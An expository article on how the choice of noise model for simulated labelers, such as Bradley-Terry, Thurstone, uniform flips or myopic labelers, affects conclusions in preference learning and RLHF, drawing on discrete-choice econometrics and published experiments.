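# Simulated labelers in preference learning: how the choice of noise model affects research conclusions

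## Simulated labelers and the noise models behind them

A simulated labeler is a program that takes the place of a person in experiments on preference learning, which trains AI systems on judgments such as "this one is better than that one". The program has access to a reward function, a rule that scores how good each behavior is. When a learning method submits two behaviors, the program compares their rewards and returns an answer. Errors are often added deliberately, because people make errors too. The researcher must choose a formula for these errors, called a noise model. Several noise models are in common use, and they produce errors on different comparisons. The choice could therefore affect which learning method looks best in a test and the conclusions a paper reports.

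### How preference learning works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. They trained agents (programs that act in an environment) to play Atari games and steer simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds on average. A neural network, the reward model, learned from their answers to assign a number to each clip, and the agent learned by trial and error to make that number as high as possible. The agent kept acting while contractors compared clips and the reward model was updated, so the contractors judged the agent's current behavior as well as its early attempts.

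Fitting the reward model takes one equation. Write r̂ for the model's score. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. For each label, training computes the logistic loss, −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)), and adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.05 if the model scores the chosen clip 3 points above the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores the chosen clip 3 points below. A label that contradicts a confident score therefore affects the model much more than one that agrees with it. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores.

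Developers now use the same recipe, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents a standard version in which the two options are two answers to one prompt, and the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Developers commonly use the scores in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the model's weights in steps of limited size so that high-scoring answers become more likely. PPO usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model; Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, write this penalty into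 the objective. KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their old one, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", whether it is a robot controller or a language model.

### Why researchers simulate the labeler

Human preference labels are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human label at about $1, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for a label from a frontier AI model. The largest dataset in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has 300,000 comparisons, which would have cost some $300,000 or more at human rates. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) rule out human input in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning in simulated robots, because it would prevent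 researchers from evaluating new algorithms quickly.

A simulated labeler also gives researchers a known true reward. Researchers who use human labelers can't observe what those people value as a number, so they have no exact standard for checking the trained agent. With a simulated labeler, they can grade the agent using the same reward that generated the answers. Lee and colleagues divide the agent's average true reward by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from comparisons led to no loss of reward. Christiano and colleagues had already used a known reward in this way on eight simulated robotics tasks, where they compared agents trained on 700 human answers with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more reward.

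In robot control, the task defines the true reward as a function of distances and speeds. Text has no such function, so researchers treat the scores of a large trained reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. A gold model is an imperfect copy of human judgment. The one in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) was 75.5% accurate on Anthropic's test set of helpfulness comparisons and 74.8% accurate on its harmlessness comparisons. Within the experiment, however, its scores are correct by definition, and any further error in the labels is one the researcher added.

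### Random utility

Most noise models derive from an idea that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He suggested that a person comparing two specimens of handwriting has an inner reaction to each, which he called the discriminal process, and judges the specimens by those reactions. Because the reactions vary from one occasion to the next, the person sometimes prefers the worse specimen.

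In its modern form, random utility, each option has a fixed value v and receives a random error e, and the chooser takes the option with the larger total. The chooser picks A when v(A) + e(A) is greater than v(B) + e(B), which is the same as saying that e(B) − e(A) is smaller than v(A) − v(B). Call the difference in value d. Then

P(A over B) = F(d),

where F(d) is the probability that the difference between the two errors falls below d. F is the link function, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. Choosing a distribution for the errors fixes the curve.

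Normally distributed errors give a normal curve, which is the Thurstone model, or probit. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, call it the oldest preference model in the literature. Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values, give the logistic curve σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry model, or logit. To derive this, let a = e^v(A) and b = e^v(B). The probability density that A's total equals some number u is a·e^(−u)·exp(−a·e^(−u)), and the probability that B's total stays below u is exp(−b·e^(−u)). Multiplying the two and substituting t = e^(−u) leaves the integral of a·exp(−(a + b)·t) over all positive t, which equals a / (a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a turns this into σ(v(A) − v(B)).

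The logistic curve can also be derived without assumptions about errors. In the lecture notes *Probabilistic Choice Models*, Heckman (2023) derives it a second time from the axioms of the psychologist Duncan Luce, which restrict choice probabilities directly. A researcher can therefore use Bradley-Terry without assuming that people's errors actually follow a Gumbel distribution.

Researchers also disagree about whose error the noise represents. Thurstone attributed it to fluctuations in a single observer's reactions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute it to differences between annotators. In their account, each annotator chooses deterministically, using a personal and biased estimate of each answer's value, and the randomness comes from drawing an annotator from the population. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* takes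 a similar view. Its simulator samples each choice from the gold model's probabilities, and the paper likens this to learning from a pool of raters, because one rater would seldom give inconsistent responses to the same question. The simulator's code is the same under either interpretation, but the implications for real people differ. If the variation lies between annotators, asking one person the same question ten times gives no more information than asking once, while asking a simulated labeler ten times gives ten independent draws.

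### The formulas, side by side

Let d now be the true reward of the better option minus that of the worse one. Each noise model gives a probability that the labeler picks the better option.

The noiseless labeler always picks the response with the higher reward. The Bradley-Terry labeler picks it with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in reward between the two responses. The Thurstone labeler picks it with probability Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the error difference. The labeler with uniform flips reverses the noiseless choice with probability ε, regardless of d.

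The Boltzmann-rational labeler picks each option, from any number of options, with probability proportional to exp(β × its value). Random utility with Gumbel errors on every option leads to the same formula with β = 1, as an online text by Rodríguez explains. For two options, the probability of picking A is exp(βv(A)) / [exp(βv(A)) + exp(βv(B))], which becomes σ(βd) when top and bottom are divided by exp(βv(A)). This is Bradley-Terry with all rewards multiplied by β, so in pairwise comparisons, a "Boltzmann-rational" labeler in one paper and a "Bradley-Terry" labeler in another can differ only in β and in what counts as an option's value. For a robot clip, that value may be the sum of rewards, a sum that gives later steps more weight, or the regret, which is how much less reward the clip earns than the best possible behavior would.

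The rationality coefficient β ranges from 0, where the labeler chooses at random, to infinity, where it makes no errors. This is the convention of Lee and colleagues, who multiply rewards by β. Aouad and colleagues divide by β instead, so a large β means many errors. β can't be inferred from labels alone, because doubling it and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A researcher fitting a reward model can therefore set β to 1 and let the learned scores absorb the scale, but one simulating a labeler has to choose β, because the true reward already has a scale.

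The table compares the models at reward gaps of 1, 3 and 6. The Thurstone row uses s = 1.81, the standard deviation of the standard logistic distribution, so that the two distributions have equal variance.

| Noise model | Probability of picking the better option | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry (Boltzmann-rational, β = 1) | σ(d) | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.9975 |
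| Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 | σ(0.5d) | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.953 |
| Thurstone, equal variance | Φ(d/1.81) | 0.709 | 0.951 | 0.9995 |
| Uniform flips, ε = 0.1 | 1 − ε | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The logistic and normal curves nearly coincide at gaps of 1 and 3 but differ in the tail. At gap 6, the Bradley-Terry labeler errs about once in 400 comparisons and the Thurstone labeler about once in 2,100. Telling the two apart from data would require thousands of labels on pairs with gaps this large. Whether it matters to fit one curve to data from the other is an old question in econometrics. Halving β has a much larger effect, raising the error rate at gap 3 from about 5% to 18%.

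With uniform flips, by contrast, the error rate stays at 10% even where the right answer is obvious. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper that tests its method on a Bradley-Terry labeler and on flips at 10% and 15%, notes that flips produce labels "that no reward function can explain". For example, suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the labeler gets every pair right 90% of the time. For a logistic reward model to predict 90% on A and B, their scores must differ by 2.2, and likewise for B and C. The scores of A and C then differ by 4.4, so the model predicts 98.8% for that pair instead of the labeler's 90%. No assignment of scores fits all three pairs.

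Human error probably combines both patterns. Christiano and colleagues assumed so when they fitted their reward model. They allowed a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random, reasoning that people's chance of a mistake does not shrink to zero as the gap grows. A random answer is right half the time, so this is equivalent to Bradley-Terry with 5% of answers flipped, and the probability of a correct answer levels off at 0.95. Yet the program that replaced the contractors in the same paper made no errors.

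### Errors with a direction

In all the models above, the labeler picks the better option more than half the time in every pair, so enough labels will reveal the right order. This does not hold for a boundedly rational labeler, because its errors come from some limit or bias and so recur in the same direction.

The short-sighted, or myopic, labeler of Lee and colleagues is the plainest example. It imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip better than the beginning. In a clip of H steps, the labeler multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(H−t), with γ = 0.9, and compares the weighted sums. Take clips of 50 steps. Clip A earns one point in each of its first ten steps and nothing afterwards; clip B earns one point in each of its last three. The true totals are 10 and 3. The weighted totals are 0.10 and 2.71, and the labeler prefers B. In the benchmark this labeler has no randomness whatever,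 so it would prefer B on every repetition, and more labels would only teach the reward model the wrong lesson more precisely. (The benchmark also has labelers that decline to answer or declare a tie.)

Errors can also depend on other features of the options. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines labelers whose mistakes depend on the size of certain features of a clip, on how similar two clips look, or on the margin between them. A labeler whose errors depend only on the margin resembles Bradley-Terry, so random and systematic error are less distinct than their names suggest. A useful way to separate them is to check whether the labeler is still more likely to choose the better option in each pair.

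### Separating the amount of noise from its form

A fair comparison of noise models matches their overall error rate, the share of labels that differ from the noiseless ones. Otherwise, if a method does well with a Bradley-Terry labeler and badly with uniform flips, the cause may be that the flips affected easy comparisons, or that they produced more errors than the Bradley-Terry labeler did.

In a dataset with equal numbers of pairs at gaps 1, 3 and 6, the Bradley-Terry labeler in the table errs on 26.9%, 4.7% and 0.25% of them respectively, or 10.6% overall. Flips with ε = 0.106 produce just as many errors but distribute them differently. Bradley-Terry puts 84% of the wrong labels on the closest pairs, so the average mislabeled pair has a gap of 1.3, compared with 3.3 under flips, which spread the errors evenly. The logistic loss magnifies this difference, because for a reward model with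 perfectly correct scores, the loss on a wrong label is 1.3 at gap 1 and 6.0 at gap 6. If the experimenter had instead compared β = 0.5 with flips of 10%, the Boltzmann-rational labeler would have made twice as many errors, and the experiment would mostly have measured the effect of the higher error rate.

Matching the noise models' error rates takes little work. The experimenter labels the same pairs under each model, counts disagreements with the noiseless labels, and tunes β or ε until the counts agree.

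A stated noise parameter is a poor substitute for a count of the labels that the noise reverses. *ABC-Align* (2026) tests a method on synthetic data in which the reward is a weighted sum of 20 random features, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reward difference. The paper describes roughly 30% of the pairs as ambiguous, meaning that the noise could change the label. But with those settings the reward differences have a standard deviation of about 6.3, and the noise reverses only about 2.5% of labels. Similarly, the error rate that results from setting β = 1 in robot control depends on the units of each task's reward.

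Even after matching, a labeler's error rate can depend on which questions a method asks, and many methods choose their own. Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and such pairs are likely to be close. A Bradley-Terry labeler will make more errors on them than on random pairs, while a flipping labeler will err equally often on both. Two methods can thus get labels of different quality from the same Bradley-Terry labeler. This difference is a real drawback of asking hard questions if human errors also cluster on close pairs, and a flaw in the comparison otherwise.

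### What a different noise model could change

The choice of noise model changes the level of performance more easily than any other result. An agent that reaches 90% of the attainable reward with clean labels may reach 70% with noisy ones. This drop matters to someone deciding how many labels to buy, but it is unsurprising, and a paper's main claim seldom rests on the exact figure.

A qualitative finding, such as the shape of a curve or the existence of an effect, can hold across noise models even when the measured level changes. Aouad and colleagues studied how much gold reward a policy can gain from M comparisons when its KL divergence from the starting model may not exceed K. They found that the gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, so beyond a certain point further optimization is useless without more labels, and adding labels increases the gain very slowly. They proved this for a simplified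 setting with normally distributed rewards, once with noiseless labels and once with Bradley-Terry labels, and the form fitted their language model experiments under both. The proof makes this agreement unsurprising, because the upper bound depends on how many options the dataset mentions and how far above average the best of that many random draws is likely to be. Label errors affect neither quantity, so the same bound would hold under uniform flips. Noise affects only the lower bound, through a constant that depends on the noise scale relative to the spread of rewards. The lower bound does require labels that reveal the right order in the long run, which a myopic labeler would not supply.

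Most papers are written to establish a ranking of methods, and there are arguments on both sides about how easily the choice of noise model changes that ranking. Sun and colleagues stress that a reward model used to choose among answers only has to put them in the right order. Best-of-n sampling picks the same answer under any order-preserving change to the scores, so on this view the exact link function should matter little. PPO with a KL penalty is more sensitive to such changes because it weighs the size of a reward gain against the penalty, so stretching the scores allows more drift from the starting model.

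Methods that try to detect bad labels give the best reason to expect reversals. One such method might filter out any label that contradicts a confident prediction of the reward model. Under uniform flips, many wrong labels fall on easy pairs, where the filter catches them. Under Bradley-Terry noise with the same error rate, most wrong labels fall on close pairs, where the model makes no confident prediction and the filter misses them. The filter could therefore beat an unfiltered method with the first labeler and merely throw away data with the second. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* deliberately creates this kind of mismatch by taking a leading denoising algorithm designed for uniform noise and giving it labels whose errors depend on the clips.

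## Logistic and normal errors in discrete choice econometrics

Economists who study choices between distinct options, such as taking the bus or driving, have long faced the same problem as researchers in preference learning. They observe what people chose, assume a distribution for the errors, and estimate how much people value each feature of the options. Daniel McFadden set out the logit model for such choices in 1974. A logit model assumes Gumbel errors, so it is misspecified if the errors follow another distribution. The harm from misspecification ranges from none to a reversed ranking. It depends less on whether the curve is logistic or normal than on how often labelers err on easy comparisons and whether one curve holds for every pair.

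### Telling one link function from another

Pairwise data can show only that the difference between the errors has a logistic distribution, not that the errors themselves are Gumbel. John Yellott examined this limit in 1977 while studying how Luce's axioms relate to the errors in Thurstone's model.

Even the curve for the difference is hard to identify. Hal Stern asked in 1992 whether paired comparison models can be told apart, and a short calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply (3 × 3 = 9), so the model predicts that labelers prefer A to C 90.0% of the time. Under Thurstone, 75% corresponds to a gap of 0.674 standard deviations, and doubling that gap gives a prediction of 91.1%. A researcher who knew the first two probabilities exactly would still need about 5,000 comparisons of A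 and C to distinguish the predictions reliably.

Zhang and Ying list several other links in use, including the linear, Weibull and Cauchy models. They judge that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone are often the most accurate when the options are close in value.

The differences are larger for easier comparisons. The table below gives the reward gap that a logistic model would assign to a single pair after unlimited answers. The gap is ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the labeler picks the better option.

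| Labeler | True gap 1 | True gap 3 | True gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Thurstone, equal variance | 0.89 | 2.96 | 7.7 |
| Half the labelers at β = 1, half at β = 0.5 | 0.74 | 2.04 | 3.67 |
| Bradley-Terry, then 10% of answers flipped | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.18 |
| Noiseless, then 10% of answers flipped | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Linear link, p = 0.5 + 0.1 × gap, at most 1 | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |

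Normal errors barely distort the quality gaps that a logistic model estimates until the labeler is nearly certain. Flips cap every estimated gap at 2.20, so the model can't distinguish a large difference in quality from an enormous one. If the labeler was noiseless before the flips, all the estimated gaps are the same size.

### The pseudo-true reward

A reward model has to fit all pairs with one set of scores. Let P(i,j) be the actual probability that labelers prefer option i to option j, and w(i,j) the share of labels spent on that pair. The average logistic loss with unlimited data is

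Σ w(i,j) × [H(P(i,j)) + KL(P(i,j) ‖ σ(r̂(i) − r̂(j)))].

H is the entropy of the answers, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows P. The scores don't affect H, so training minimizes the KL divergence from the actual answer probabilities to the model's, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The scores that achieve this minimum are the pseudo-true reward. If the data come from a Bradley-Terry labeler, the minimum divergence is zero and the pseudo-true reward equals the true reward up to a constant.

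Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved a property in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that makes the pseudo-true reward easier to find. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r̂(i) to zero gives Σ w(i,j) × [P(i,j) − σ(r̂(i) − r̂(j))] = 0, where the sum is over opponents j. The fitted model reproduces each option's average win rate, although it may be wrong about every individual pair.

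An example with three items shows what a misspecified fit can lose. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be either (10, 1, 0) or (10, 9, 0). The labeler compares all pairs equally often, and 10% of its answers are flips of the correct one. In both cases A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 90% of the time, so the two datasets are statistically identical. By symmetry the fitted scores have the form a, 0 and −a. A's win rates against B and C add up to 1.8, so the fit must satisfy

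σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.8,

which gives a ≈ 1.63. The model predicts 84% for A against B and for B against C, and 96% for A against C. All three predictions are wrong, but A's average is 90%, as it should be.

The fitted scores for A, B and C are 1.63, 0 and −1.63 whether the true rewards are (10, 1, 0) or (10, 9, 0), so the model gives B the same value as a coin toss between A and C. The true value of the toss is 5, which is much better than B in the first case and much worse in the second. The scores preserve the order of the options, but the labels carry no information about the strength of preference.

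This matters whenever a policy must act under uncertainty. Suppose the reward is A for a correct answer, B for admitting not knowing, and C for a wrong answer. A policy that is right with probability p should answer if p is greater than (B − C) / (A − C). That threshold is 10% for the first set of true rewards and 90% for the second, but it is 50% for the fitted scores in both cases. Sun and colleagues' argument that the right order is enough therefore doesn't extend to a policy that must decide whether to risk a wrong answer.

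Normal errors distort a logistic model's reward estimates far less than random flips do. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 4, 3 and 0, a logistic model fitted to an equal-variance Thurstone labeler converges to a gap of 0.91 between A and B and 3.07 between B and C, where the true gaps are 1 and 3. The threshold for answering moves from 75% to 77%. With a noiseless labeler and 10% flips, it would move to 50%.

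The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores also depend on the measure of fit. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines them by least squares on the log-odds of each pair instead of by KL divergence. For the three items with flips, this gives scores of 1.46, 0 and −1.46. The order and the indifference are the same as before, but the scale is about a tenth smaller.

Munos and colleagues propose dropping the reward model and learning the probabilities P(i,j) directly, with a preference model that takes both options as input. This removes the misfit, because such a model can predict 90% for all three pairs, but it doesn't recover the strength of preference. B beats C 90% of the time and loses to A 90% of the time, so B wins exactly half its comparisons with the coin toss between A and C, whatever the true rewards are.

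Win rates and average rewards can also rank policies differently when Bradley-Terry holds exactly. In an example from the same paper, three options have rewards ln 9, ln 2 and 0, and a constraint forces any policy that uses the best option to use the worst one twice as often. Mixing the best and worst options in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, against 0.69 for always choosing the middle option, yet the middle option wins 50 of 99 comparisons with the mixture. A researcher who scores agents by true reward, as most simulated studies do, therefore assumes that strength of preference matters.

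### Unequal error variance and the choice of pairs

The simulated labelers described so far apply the same curve to every pair. People may not, because some options are harder to judge than others. Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches analyzed unequal error variance in probit models in 1985. In pairwise comparisons, unequal variance can reverse the estimated order of the options.

Suppose A is a long technical answer that labelers judge erratically, while B and C are short and easy to judge. The true rewards are 2.5, 2 and 0. The difference between the two errors is normal, with a standard deviation of 4 in any comparison that involves A and 1 in the comparison of B with C. Then 55% of labelers prefer A to B, 73% prefer A to C, and 98% prefer B to C. The majority is right on every pair, but if the pairs are equally common, B wins 71% of its comparisons and A wins 64%. A Bradley-Terry fit has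 to match these averages, so it places B above A by 0.23. In this logistic fit, A's narrow majority over B is outweighed by the fact that B beats C much more often than A does.

The outcome also depends on which pairs the experimenter sampled. If the experimenter draws both options independently from the same pool, the fit puts A first as long as C makes up less than about 17% of the pool, and B first otherwise. Munos and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces the preferences exactly, then for any sampling distribution that includes a pair the fit mispredicts, there is another distribution over the same options with a different best-fitting reward. The proof uses the win-rate property. If the fit mispredicts how often y beats y′, sampling y′ more often changes y's actual and predicted average win rates by different amounts. The two averages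 are then no longer equal under the old scores, so the fit must change.

When developers train in rounds, collecting new comparisons from each improved policy, the best Bradley-Terry reward shifts as bad answers like C become rare, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues expect that developers would have to relearn the reward model in each round. They expect a preference model to carry over better between rounds, because its ideal solution does not depend on how often each pair occurs.

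The choice of noise model also affects experiments that compare ways of selecting questions. With a Bradley-Terry labeler and a sufficiently flexible reward model, all selection methods that connect all the options eventually converge to the same reward and differ only in speed. With any other labeler, two selection methods can converge to different rewards. A researcher who tests only on Bradley-Terry labels can't observe this difference.

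### Scale mistaken for taste

Only the product of β and the reward can be estimated from choices, so a group of careless labelers looks like a group with weaker preferences. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere drew attention to this confusion between scale and taste in 1993.

Suppose a careful group and a hurried group both value accuracy twice as much as brevity. A logistic fit gives the careful group weights of 2 and 1, and the hurried group, with half the β, weights of 1 and 0.5. The ratio is the same in both groups, so their tastes agree, but someone who compared only the weights on accuracy would conclude that hurried people care half as much about it. To check for this, a researcher can plot one group's weights against the other's. If the points lie on a straight line through the origin, a difference in scale is enough to explain them.

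The same confusion can occur within a single reward model. If careful experts label medical answers and hurried workers label recipes, equal differences in true quality produce smaller score gaps for recipes. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected because it compares answers to the same prompt. PPO with one KL penalty for all prompts will change the policy less on recipes. A simulated labeler with the same β for every prompt does not create this problem.

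### When the wrong curve changes only the scale

Under some conditions, using the wrong link function only multiplies all the estimated rewards by a constant. Paul Ruud (1983) and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan (1989) studied when coefficients are correct up to such a constant.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights θ, and let x be the difference between the two options' features, so that the true gap is θ·x. The labels may follow any link, as long as they depend on x only through θ·x. A researcher fits a logistic model with weights w to these labels. The logistic loss is convex in the predicted gap w·x, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing each predicted gap with its average over all pairs with the same true gap can't raise the average loss. Suppose this average is proportional to the true gap, as it is when x follows a normal distribution centered on zero. Then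 for every w, some multiple of θ fits at least as well, and the logistic fit converges to cθ for some constant c. The constant is positive if the labeler tends to favor the better option.

This result covers normal errors, linear links and uniform flips. Synthetic benchmarks with a linear reward and normally distributed features are therefore unlikely to show an effect of the link, and robustness on them is weak evidence of robustness in other settings. The result does not cover the three-item example, because each item has its own free score and the feature differences take only six values. It also does not cover unequal error variance, because the labels then depend on more than the true gap.

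Whether the constant c matters depends on how the researcher limits the policy. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, considers the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed KL budget. Under that policy, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), with λ set so that the policy uses the whole budget. Doubling every reward doubles λ and leaves the policy unchanged. With a fixed penalty λ, as is usual in PPO, doubling the rewards changes the policy. A comparison at equal KL divergence therefore excludes the link's effect on reward scale, which a comparison at an equal penalty would include.

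### Wrong labels and near-certain answers

Jerry Hausman, Jason Abrevaya and Fiona Scott-Morton modeled mislabeled answers in 1998. If answers are flipped at the same rate ε in both directions, the probability of choosing A becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)F(d), where F(d) is the probability before flipping. An ordinary logit fit to such data compresses large gaps, as in the table above. A researcher can estimate ε along with the rewards if the data include very easy comparisons, because any errors on those must be flips. Christiano and colleagues instead fixed the share of random answers at 10%.

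A correction of this kind can't always restore the strength of preference. In the three-item example, the corrected model must satisfy 0.1 + 0.8σ(d) = 0.9 for every pair, so σ(d) = 1, which requires an infinite gap d. The model matches the data perfectly in the limit but still doesn't distinguish (10, 1, 0) from (10, 9, 0).

Even with a correctly specified model, reward gaps are hard to estimate accurately when choice probabilities are near 0 or 1. The error in a reward gap is the error in the probability p divided by p(1 − p), so an error of 0.001 becomes 0.004 when p is 0.5 and about 0.1 when p is 0.99. Sun and colleagues derive a bound with this factor for neural reward models and conclude that comparisons should pair options that are fairly close in reward.

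Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how such errors affect predictions for pairs missing from the data. They prove that, for any smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1, a predicted preference can be arbitrarily sensitive to small changes in another preference near certainty. In their example, the training data compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B. C beats B only 2% of the time. One trained model gives A a 99.99% chance of beating C and another gives it 98.01%, a difference that a test on those pairs would hardly reveal. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model gives A a 99.5% chance against B (the paper prints 96%), and the second gives it 50%. With a normal link, the same inputs produce 95% and 50%, so changing only the link raises the first model's predicted error rate on the unseen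 pair from 0.5% to about 5%.

Xu and Kankanhalli also tested for this effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model. They created datasets of stated preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, and no example compared the first with the third. The share of comparisons in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. They trained the model three times on each dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies a logistic loss directly to the policy, without a separate reward model. The trained models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data, but some of these swings fell outside the region where the theory predicts high sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that biases in the language model and difficulties in optimization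 explain the mismatch. The experiment therefore supports the general concern better than the exact formula.

In the extreme case of a noiseless labeler, every answer probability is 0 or 1, so the logistic loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow, and no finite pseudo-true reward exists. The size of the gaps in a trained model then depends on the network's limits, the regularization and when training stopped.

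### Estimating rewards without choosing a link

Econometricians have also developed methods that do not assume a particular link. One is the maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975. It selects the reward whose order agrees with the most pairwise choices. In the example with the erratically judged answer A, it recovers the right order, because the order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. The estimator ignores the strength of preference.

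Later methods estimate the curve along with the reward, on the assumption that a single curve applies to all pairs. Kallus adapts three of them to policies:

- PSPO follows Cosslett's method of 1983. For each candidate policy, it finds the rising curve that best explains the answers, and then picks the policy with the best fit.
- OSPO follows Klein and Spady's method of 1993. It estimates, for each candidate, how often labelers prefer an option at every value of the predicted gap, and substitutes this smoothed estimate for the logistic curve. Small errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
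- RSPO follows Han's method of 1987. It compares pairs with other pairs and favors policies that predict larger gaps where the labeler chose the first option than where it chose the second.

Labels can reveal the strength of preference even when the curve is unknown, because reward gaps add up. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If labelers choose A over B as often as they choose B over C, those two gaps must be equal, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. With three or more options per prompt and enough variety in the gaps, such comparisons determine all rewards up to scale and an added constant.

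This measuring procedure needs a curve that keeps rising, so Kallus's guarantees for OSPO and RSPO require a link whose slope stays above zero. That rules out a labeler that is noiseless except for uniform flips. In the three-item example, every gap produces the same 90%, so the labels don't show which gaps are larger. The methods also assume that error variance is the same for every pair, so leaving the link unknown protects against a wrong curve but not against all the departures that econometricians have studied.

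### Direct tests in reward learning

Few experiments in reward learning vary only the link. Kallus ran one with 20 normally distributed context variables, ten actions and a small neural network as the policy. Each of 1,000 repetitions used 1,000 labeled pairs. The link was an equal mixture of two logistic curves, σ(4(u − s)) and σ(4(u + s)), as if half the labelers had a fixed bias toward one option and half toward the other. It is logistic at s = 0 and becomes almost flat around u = 0 as s grows to 1.5.

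All the methods did well with logistic labels. DPO, which assumes a logistic link, got worse as s increased, and so did RSPO, which uses a logistic approximation in practice. PSPO did worse overall, but its performance barely changed with s. OSPO had the highest average reward at every s, so the noise model changed how much an unknown-link method gained over DPO but not which method did best.

Raising s also adds labeling errors. At u = 0.5 the labeler picks the better option 88% of the time with s = 0 and only 51% with s = 1.5. This loss of information could explain part of DPO's decline. But PSPO declined only slightly with equally noisy labels, so most of DPO's decline probably comes from the wrong curve.

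Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, tested five methods on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with logistic and linear labels. Two of the methods, ZPG and Sign-SZPO, improve a policy by trying small random changes to it. ZPG, from their earlier paper, converts the labeler's answers into an estimated difference in value by inverting an assumed logistic curve. Sign-SZPO uses only the direction of the preference, and the evolution strategy keeps whichever policy the labeler prefers, so neither needs a curve. The table gives the average final return with its confidence interval.

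| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 ± 73 | 1,346 ± 44 | 3,079 ± 86 | 2,831 ± 101 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 ± 96 | 1,542 ± 107 | 3,055 ± 90 | 3,006 ± 94 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 ± 36 | 224 ± 40 | 1,858 ± 131 | 1,443 ± 115 |
| Online DPO | 537 ± 45 | 305 ± 51 | 1,250 ± 46 | 1,213 ± 35 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 ± 78 | −37 ± 57 | 195 ± 27 | 195 ± 26 |

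ZPG has the highest average with logistic labels on both robots, and Sign-SZPO has the highest with linear labels. A reversal like this would mislead a researcher who tested on only one labeler. The evidence for it is modest, though, because the two methods' intervals overlap everywhere except on HalfCheetah with linear labels. Both methods are far ahead of the other three with either type of label.

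Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to the mismatch. A wrong curve still gives ZPG the right direction for each step but distorts the step's size, which makes training less stable. But the evolution strategy assumes no link, and its return on Hopper fell by 415 points with linear labels, more than ZPG's did. The change of labeler must therefore have affected more than the match between labels and method. It may have changed the number of errors, which depends on the slope chosen for each curve.

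Neither experiment used a normal link. The calculations above suggest that using one would be a milder test than either, unless many comparisons were nearly certain.

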